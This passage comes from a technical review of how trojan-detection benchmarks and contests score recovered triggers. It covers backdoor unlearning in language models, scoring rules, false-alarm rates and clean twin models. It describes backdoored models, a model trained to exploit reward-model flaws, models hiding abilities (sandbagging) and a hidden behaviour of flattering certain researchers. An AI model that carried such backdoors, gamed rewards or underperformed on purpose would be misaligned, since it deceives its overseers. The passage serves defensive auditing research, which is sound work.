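Neither study traced a trigger that a search tool had found, but Kulumba and colleagues tested some alternative triggers. The Latin phrase worked 98.9% of the time in its original order. Four of the five other orders worked at least 96% of the time, and the complete reversal worked 69.8% of the time. The researchers suggest that word order matters little because the model assembles each word separately and then adds the results. If so, the reordered phrases would use the same pathway as the original, but this remains an inference because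 the tracing experiments used the original phrase, with its tokens scrambled as the control.

### Removing one trigger to test another

A tester could instead train the model to ignore the candidate and check whether the planted trigger also stops working. If it does, it would often be wrong to conclude that the two belong to the same trojan, as Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) show in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*. They studied six language models, each with up to eight planted trojans. Each trojan had its own three-word trigger and its own behaviour, such as switching to French or German, writing in capitals or printing "MY NAME IS BOB". They removed one trojan at a time by training the model to continue normally after that trojan's trigger.

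In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German trojan also suppressed the French one, and so did removing either of the trojans that controlled letter case. Removing the "BOB" trojan left the French one almost unchanged. Further training on ordinary text did not suppress the French trojan, so the model was not simply forgetting its trojans. In the larger Gaperon model, removing either language trojan removed the other.

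To explain the pattern, Bouger and colleagues measured how much each removal changed the activity of every component $\ell$ in the model, and compared the changes from two removals, $i$ and $j$:

$$\mathrm{CASD}_{i,j} = \sum_{\ell} \big|\bar d_i^{(\ell)} - \bar d_j^{(\ell)}\big|.$$

Here $\bar d_i^{(\ell)}$ is the average change in component $\ell$ after removal $i$, on prompts containing the trigger of interest. A low total means the two removals changed the same components by similar amounts. That trigger tended to work less often when the total was lower, with an average rank correlation of 0.93 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.72 in the larger Gaperon model. The measure ignores the direction of each change, so two removals with a low total can still affect a component in different ways.

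The removal test can also fail in the opposite direction. When Qiao, Yang and Li trained an image classifier to ignore one recovered patch, the planted patch often kept working, even though both patches activated the same trojan.

Part of the transfer between language-model trojans may come from the form of the triggers. Every trigger was three unusual words, and Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have learned to ignore any phrase of that kind. Their control run contained no trigger phrases. A better control would train the model to ignore three rare words that nobody had planted, then measure how many of the real triggers still worked.

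## How benchmarks should score partial, alternative and false triggers

Benchmark designers have scored trigger searches by overlap with the planted patch, shared wording, effect, an average of effect and wording, multiple-choice questions, and a judge's reading of a written report. The choice of scoring rule can reverse a method's ranking, as it did for ARCA in the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge.

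### Overlap with the planted patch

The challenge's 2022 edition used image classifiers and had separate tracks for different tasks, as Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) describe in *The Trojan Detection Challenge*. In one track, entrants judged which networks were trojaned, in another they named the target label, and in a third they marked the location and shape of the planted trigger, a rectangle of randomly coloured pixels. All 2,000 networks in the third track were trojaned, and entrants received the answers for 500 of them to develop their methods.

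The organizers scored the marked area by intersection over union. If $A$ is the set of pixels an entrant marks and $B$ is the set the planted trigger covers, the score is

$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

This measure is strict. Suppose the trigger is a 10-by-10-pixel square, and an entrant marks a square of the same size but three pixels too far right and three too low. The squares share 49 pixels and together cover 151, so the score is only 0.32.

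The winning team averaged 28.4% at locating triggers, the runner-up 28.1% and the third team, Exness, 11.1%. Neural Cleanse, the organizers' baseline, got 6.6%. Scores were far higher in the other tracks, where the best team named the target label correctly for 98.6% of networks and Exness, which had the best detector, separated trojaned from clean networks almost perfectly. The tracks used different networks, so the comparison is rough, but an overall average would have hidden how much better teams were at detecting trojans than at working out what the triggers looked like.

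Entrants in the trigger track submitted the trigger's area but not its colours, so nobody could test whether their answers activated the trojan. The inverted checkerboard that Qiao and colleagues found works as a trigger, but neither scoring by area nor comparing pixel colours would show this. The first would give it full marks if it lay where the planted checkerboard did, and the second would give it zero.

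Scoring by overlap also penalizes a tool for finding only a small part of the trigger, even when that part is enough to activate the trojan. The fragment of the Firefox logo that TABOR recovered would have an IoU of about 0.10, though it was probably enough. The problem was likely smaller in the 2022 contest, because Mazeika and colleagues trained their networks to respond specifically to the planted pattern.

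### Shared words and tokens

The 2023 challenge's recall score is the text equivalent of overlap, and random sentences did as well on it as the leading teams. Some researchers instead count recovered tokens, as *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) does for trojans that make a language model write longer and more expensive answers. In one test with the three-token trigger "Tell me seriously", a search method called CSO recovered 26 of 30 tokens and a competing method recovered 7. The total of 30 implies ten runs. When the trigger was the single token "seriously", both methods recovered it in all ten runs, so a benchmark that used only one-token triggers would have rated them as equal.

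Token totals give proper credit for fragments, but they can hide how often a tool found the whole phrase. On another test in the same paper, the competing method recovered 15 of 30 tokens. It may have found the whole phrase in five runs and nothing in the other five, or one or two tokens in every run and never the whole phrase. Publishing the count for each run would show which happened.

For triggers such as "Quartz ledger:", Khilar instead required the method's top candidate to be one of the trigger's own tokens. Synonyms and words from decoy phrases earned nothing. A separate shortlist score recorded whether a trigger token appeared in the top five. The tokenizer splits "Quartz ledger:" into four tokens, so "ledger" alone counts as a full recovery. Khilar argues that an auditor who has this word can test the obvious completions in minutes. That is reasonable for a short phrase, but the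 colon is also one of the four tokens, and an auditor who received only the colon would learn very little.

One paper can therefore count a trigger as recovered after finding a single token while another requires the entire string, so their recovery rates aren't comparable. Papers also differ in which cases they count. *CSO-LLM* (2026) excluded the trigger "mb" from its test of the older tool PICCOLO because that token was missing from the list PICCOLO searches. The exclusion is fair in a comparison of search procedures, but a benchmark meant to guide users should count the case as a miss, since an attacker can choose any token.

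A similarity score also needs a baseline. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) provides one for agents trained by reinforcement learning, whose triggers are sequences of actions. It compares 100 recovered sequences with the planted one, and compares both with 100 sequences from a clean agent. The recovered sequences were closer to the planted trigger than either was to the clean agent's sequences.

The paper concludes that its search found the real trigger and not an arbitrary adversarial sequence. The comparison doesn't quite establish that, because the clean agent's sequences were samples of ordinary behaviour and had not been optimized to cause a failure. A stronger baseline would be to run the same search on the clean agent and measure how close the results come to the planted trigger.

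### Effect, and effect averaged with wording

Scoring triggers only by their effect, as in the 2024 contest on unlocking Llama-2 models, avoids having to judge how closely they resemble the planted ones. But it also gives full credit for exploiting weaknesses unrelated to the trojan.

The 2023 challenge tried to reward both kinds of success by averaging effect and recall. An entry typical of the leaders finds strings that produce nearly all the targets but resemble the planted triggers no more than random sentences do. It scores 0.97 for effect and 0.16 for recall, an average of 0.565.

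Entry B recovers every planted trigger for 40 of the 80 targets and submits random sentences for the other 40. Only the recovered triggers work, so its effect score is about 0.50. Its recall is 1 on the first 40 targets and about 0.15 on the rest, which gives 0.575. The average of the two scores is about 0.54, so Entry B loses to Entry A, even though Entry A recovered almost nothing and Entry B solved half of a problem that no team in the contest solved at all.

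The cause is that the two scores have different floors and different difficulty. Almost every serious entrant could get close to 1 for effect, while 0.15 of the recall score was available for guessing. A simple correction is to rescale recall so that guessing earns zero:

$$\text{rescaled recall} = \frac{\text{recall} - 0.15}{1 - 0.15}.$$

Another is to multiply the scores so that success on one can't make up for failure on the other. The TrojAI programme did this when it scored attempts to remove trojans. According to Reese and colleagues, its measure multiplied the proportional fall in ASR by the share of the model's accuracy that survived the repair. A team could not win by destroying the model along with the trojan. These are the results of the different rules for the two entries:

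| Rule | Entry A | Entry B |
|---|---|---|
| Average of effect and recall | 0.565 | 0.538 |
| Average with rescaled recall | 0.491 | 0.500 |
| Product of effect and recall | 0.155 | 0.288 |
| Product with rescaled recall | 0.011 | 0.250 |

Entry B wins under every rule except the one the contest used. Its team could have won under that rule too by replacing the random sentences with any strings that worked, which the simplest searches could find. That would have raised its average to nearly 0.8 without recovering another planted trigger.

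A product is better than an average here, but it still combines facts that readers need separately. A product of 0.25 could come from a tool that recovers half the triggers and fails on the rest, or from one whose strings always work but only slightly resemble the planted triggers.

### Multiple choice and written reports

People can sometimes recognize a trigger in an image that matches it poorly pixel by pixel. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) therefore scored tools by how often people could identify the trigger from the images each tool produced for a trojaned network. People chose from eight options, which always included the right answer, and a separate group of 100 people judged each tool. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, and no single tool led people to the right answer more than half the time on average.

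The chance level is exact, which is an advantage over text similarity. A score of 50% becomes 43% after the same rescaling as above. But in practice an auditor has no list of eight possibilities to choose from. If the trigger is a picture of a clownfish and none of the other options is orange, a vague orange shape is enough to identify it. The score therefore depends on the wrong options as well as on the tool, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that details of the survey may have affected their results. They also tried replacing the people with CLIP, a program that matches images with text, but it was less accurate. A benchmark that switched from people to CLIP could not compare its new scores with its old ones.

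The format also can't measure false alarms, because participants would have to choose one of the eight triggers even if the images came from a clean network.

Some hidden behaviours are too broad to compare with a string or a patch, so benchmark designers ask for a written description and have a judge grade it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models with hidden behaviours. One model, for example, gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else. An AI agent questions each model and then submits up to ten predictions. A second language model judges, with only a yes or no, whether any of them matches the planted behaviour.

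The rubric requires a prediction that "strongly implies" the true behaviour and rules out vague observations. Because the judge assesses meaning, a correct description in different words can pass, whereas a text-similarity score would reject it. The rubric is less clear about triggers. The investigating agent's instructions require it to name what activates the behaviour, but the judge's rubric requires only the "core behavioral pattern or constraint". Someone who reported that the model above flatters everybody would have the behaviour right but the trigger wrong, and reasonable judges could disagree about whether to accept that answer.

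Allowing ten predictions also makes a lucky match more likely. If each prediction has an independent 5% chance of matching, the chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. Nine wrong predictions don't lower the score if the tenth is right, and the instructions encourage agents to finish with close to ten candidates if the evidence supports that many.

False leads reduced some scores indirectly. One tool was meant to make the models more honest, but it often made them report faults they didn't have. On one group of models, the agent's success rate was 11 percentage points lower with this tool than without it, because the agent spent its effort on the wrong ideas.

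Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove the odd behaviours the original Llama model already had, so an agent might report a real problem that nobody planted and get no credit for it. The judge compares the report with the recorded answer and never tests it on the model. Every model in the benchmark also has a planted behaviour, and the agent knows this, so the success rate does not measure what the agent would report after examining a clean model.

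### What a false alarm costs

Detection scores are computed on both clean and trojaned models, but the share of trojaned models is usually far higher than in a real collection. Half of the networks in the 2022 challenge's detection track were trojaned. In BEAGLE, Cheng and colleagues tested scanners on 20 trojaned and 20 clean models for each attack. An even mix makes efficient use of a small test set, but it makes alarms look more reliable than they would be in a real collection.

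If a detector catches a share $d$ of trojaned models and wrongly flags a share $f$ of clean ones, and a share $\pi$ of all models are trojaned, the share of its alarms that are right is

$$\frac{d\pi}{d\pi + f(1-\pi)}.$$

Suppose a detector catches 90% of trojaned models and flags 5% of clean ones. Among 10,000 models, half of them trojaned, it raises 4,500 correct alarms and 250 false ones, so 95% of its alarms are right. If only 1% of the 10,000 are trojaned, the same detector raises 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so only 15% are right.

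For nine in ten alarms to be right in the second collection, the detector could flag no more than about one clean model in a thousand. To be 95% confident that its false-alarm rate was that low, the organizers would have to test it on about 3,000 clean models and see no false alarms. The test set for the 2022 detection track had about 500 clean networks, and a detector with no false alarms on them could still have a false-alarm rate of 0.6%. At that rate, more than a third of its alarms in the second collection would be wrong, even if it caught every trojan.

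TrojAI's organizers found that the formula for scoring detection could distort what teams worked on. At first they ranked teams mainly by cross-entropy, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes. If a team gives a clean model a 90% probability of being trojaned, the penalty is 2.3. At 99% it is 4.6, and at 100% it is infinite. Reese and colleagues report that teams responded by clipping their probabilities to keep them from getting too close to 0 or 1. Teams also spent considerable time adjusting probabilities, time they could have used to improve their detectors.

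The programme later switched to the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen trojaned model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. AUC depends only on how a detector ranks models, not on the share of trojaned models in the test, so users can't use it to predict how many alarms they will get or how many will be false. Benchmarks should report AUC alongside the detection rate at a fixed, low false-alarm rate.

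### Should any working trigger count?

The argument for crediting any working trigger is that someone deciding whether to use a model needs to know that a short string can take control of it, and gains little from knowing which string the attacker intended. Bullwinkel and colleagues designed their scanner on this view. Requiring the exact string can also penalize a good search method, because if twenty strings work equally well, their effects may not show which one was in the training data.

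The main objection to functional credit is that clean models have working triggers too, as Tao and colleagues found. Such credit is therefore fair only if the benchmark includes a clean model for comparison. Experiments by Qiao and colleagues showed that a single working trigger may not be enough to repair a model, so a tool meant to guide repairs should have to return several different triggers.

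Exact recovery matters more when a benchmark is supposed to test understanding. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues show why in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which describes a contest between teams of auditors. They trained a language model on invented documents about 52 flaws in reward models, the programs that grade a model's answers during training. According to one document, reward models prefer recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of these flaws, and it began to exploit the other five too.

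An auditor could have found many of this model's real odd behaviours without realizing what connected them, and a list of those would not have predicted the behaviours that training had never directly rewarded. The organizers therefore accepted a report only if it identified the root cause and more than 90% of the odd behaviours. Three of the four teams succeeded. The fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, found less than 15% of the behaviours and never identified the cause.

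Cheng and colleagues give a practical reason for wanting to know the cause. They compare their work to investigating a computer break-in, where analysts study one attack to find others like it. Their method, BEAGLE, starts with a few inputs that contain a trigger and separates the trigger from the original image. When the researchers tried the extracted triggers directly on other models that had suffered the same type of attack, they identified trojaned models with 55% to 83% accuracy. Scanners built from the general properties of the triggers reached 88% to 98%, so in this case understanding the type of attack was more useful than having an exact copy of one trigger.

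The argument for exact recovery holds only if the recorded trigger is the true cause of the behaviour, and sometimes it isn't. In one entrant's tests, the official trigger for Jane Street's warm-up model hardly ever worked. "Mentions of pi" would have been a better description than the answer key, but a grader comparing it with the recorded digits would have marked it wrong. A test of understanding should score answers against the condition the model actually learned, which organizers can find only by experimenting on the model.

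If organizers can use only one of the two scores, they should use functional credit with a clean comparison model. The main weakness of functional credit is that it can't identify the attacker's own trigger, but users often don't need to know that trigger. If organizers score only exact recovery, they can reject a correct description because they misunderstood their own trojan.

### Checking the answer key

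None of the benchmarks and contests described so far has all the safeguards these problems call for. The scheme below is an inference from their results, not an established standard, and would need testing before anyone relied on it.

The organizers should first test the planted trigger, exactly as recorded, on inputs not used for training, and publish its ASR and false trigger rate. The 2022 challenge had a similar rule in its track for building hard-to-detect trojans, which required each trigger to succeed more than 97% of the time. A weaker trigger can still be worth including. Four of the twelve triggers in the benchmark by Casper and colleagues were ordinary objects such as forks and doughnuts, and they succeeded on only 31% to 43% of images. But a tool shouldn't lose credit because its answer works no better than the planted trigger.

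Benchmark designers should also check that the answer can be found. Before their contest, Marks and colleagues confirmed that the trained model could describe all 52 flaws when asked about the invented study that listed them.

The next step is to measure how the model responds to near misses. For a text trigger, the organizers can delete each token in turn, test random fragments of it, and compare synonyms with unrelated words of similar length. For a patch, they can move it, crop it and change its colours. They can also run a short search from the planted trigger, as Straznickas and colleagues proposed, and record how much stronger a response it finds. Maloyan and colleagues describe a companion test that searches from random points and measures how often, or how quickly, it finds any working trigger.

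The resulting map indicates how much an exact match should count. If dozens of neighbours work as well as the planted trigger, a tool that returns one of them has done nearly as well as possible. Finding a different string is more surprising, and deserves a closer look, when only the planted trigger works.

### Clean twins in the test

Each trojaned model should have at least one clean twin. This is practical for fine-tuned models because one twin can serve every trojaned copy trained from the same base model on the same clean data.

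The organizers should keep secret which clean model is paired with which trojaned one. Reese and colleagues report that detection became much easier when TrojAI fine-tuned its models from one source model, because teams could examine how a model's weights differed from the source's. An entrant who knew the pairing would have the same advantage.

The test set should also include the twins, without labels, to test whether the tools wrongly flag them. Such controls can change how a method is judged. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the UK AI Security Institute included three harmless decoys among models that hid their abilities, its auditors wrongly flagged all three in the first phase. Entrants shouldn't know how many models are clean, because they could adjust their number of alarms to match.

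### Three scores instead of one

For detection, entrants give each model a probability of being trojaned. The organizers publish the AUC and the detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate, such as 1%. They also calculate what share of alarms would be correct if one model in a hundred were trojaned.

For functional recovery, the organizers measure how much a candidate trigger $t$ adds to the target behaviour in the trojaned model, and subtract what it adds in the clean twin:

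$$E(t) = \big[\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{trojaned}}(t) - b_{\text{trojaned}}\big] - \big[\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{clean}}(t) - b_{\text{clean}}\big].$$

Here $b$ is how often each model shows the behaviour with no trigger. The credit is $E(t)$ divided by the value of $E$ for the planted trigger, limited to between 0 and 1.

Suppose a string raises the share of harmful requests that a trojaned model answers from 20% to 80%, and raises the clean twin's share from 10% to 30%. The string adds 60 percentage points in the trojaned model and 20 in the clean twin, so $E(t)$ is 40 points. If $E$ is 70 points for the planted trigger, the string scores 40/70, or about 0.57.

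This formula gives natural triggers slightly too much credit, because the search fitted them to the trojaned model. If the same tool finds an equally strong trigger for the same behaviour in the twin, the organizers should withhold the functional credit.

For exact recovery, the organizers compare the candidate with the planted trigger and rescale the similarity so that guessing scores zero. The guesses used to set this zero point should look like plausible triggers and be as many as each entrant may submit. With a chance level of 0.15, the 2023 winners' recall of 0.167 would have been rescaled to 0.02.

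Benchmarks can use the F1 score to give partial credit for fragments. It combines the share of reported tokens that are in the trigger with the share of trigger tokens that are in the report. If each word is one token and the planted trigger is "Tell me seriously", a report of "Tell seriously" scores 0.8 and "Tell them seriously" scores 0.67. A string of 30 tokens that includes the whole phrase scores only 0.18, so entrants can't gain by submitting long passages. The organizers could also give common tokens less weight, so that finding the colon in "Quartz ledger:" would add much less to the score than finding "ledger".

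With separate scores, the organizers don't have to decide how many points of resemblance are worth one point of effect. Some typical reports would come out like this:

| Reported trigger | Functional credit | Exact-recovery credit |
|---|---|---|
| The planted trigger | Full | Full |
| A fragment that works as well | Full | Partial |
| An unrelated string that works only on the trojaned model | High | None |
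| A close copy that does not work | None | High |
| An unrelated string that works equally well on the clean twin | None | None |

A few triggers can't easily be scored against one recorded string, because the planted trigger is a class of inputs or the model has generalized it into one. Starting boards for the Game of Life are an example. Entrants could instead submit a rule, and the organizers could use it to predict which of several hundred new inputs will activate the trojan. Half of the inputs should activate it and half should be near misses, so that random guessing would score about 50%. For the model that responded to pi, the near misses might include other constants and other long numbers.

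This would test a description against the model's behaviour, which neither a text comparison nor a judge with an answer key can do. *AuditBench* already instructs the investigating agent to record similar prompts that did not produce the behaviour, so the evidence this test needs is not unusual.

### The price of a wrong report

Entrants should be able to report several triggers, but each wrong one should cost something. If a correct report earns 1 point and a wrong one loses a quarter of a point, a report with probability $p$ of being right is worth making only if

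$$p - \tfrac{1}{4}(1-p) > 0,$$

which means $p$ must be above 20%. A guess with a 5% chance of success would lose 0.19 points on average, whereas ten such guesses in a contest with no penalty could produce a success 40% of the time. The penalty has a fixed limit, so one confident mistake can't ruin an entry as it could under TrojAI's cross-entropy score.

A report is wrong if its string has no more effect than adding nothing, but an alternative trigger is not wrong, however little it resembles the planted one. A string that works equally well on the clean twin is a real weakness that nobody planted, so entrants should state for each trigger whether they think it was planted or natural. An entrant who correctly labels a natural weakness has given the user accurate information and shouldn't lose points, but calling it a planted trojan is a false alarm.

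The labels would also show how often tools can tell the two apart once they have a working trigger, which existing benchmarks don't show. Organizers can settle most of these cases with the twin, and they should try any disputed trigger on several other clean models.

Repeated attempts can undermine any of these scores. TrojAI let teams submit a detector roughly every 12 hours, so they could improve their results by trial and error without building a better detector. Reese and colleagues held back another set of models to measure this. A benchmark for trigger recovery needs held-back models even more, because a planted trigger is useless as a test once entrants know it.

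The 1% false-alarm rate and the quarter-point penalty are judgements, and other organizers might reasonably choose different values. Organizers should publish every reported trigger with its measured success rates on the trojaned model and the twin, so that anyone who prefers other values can recalculate the ranking.
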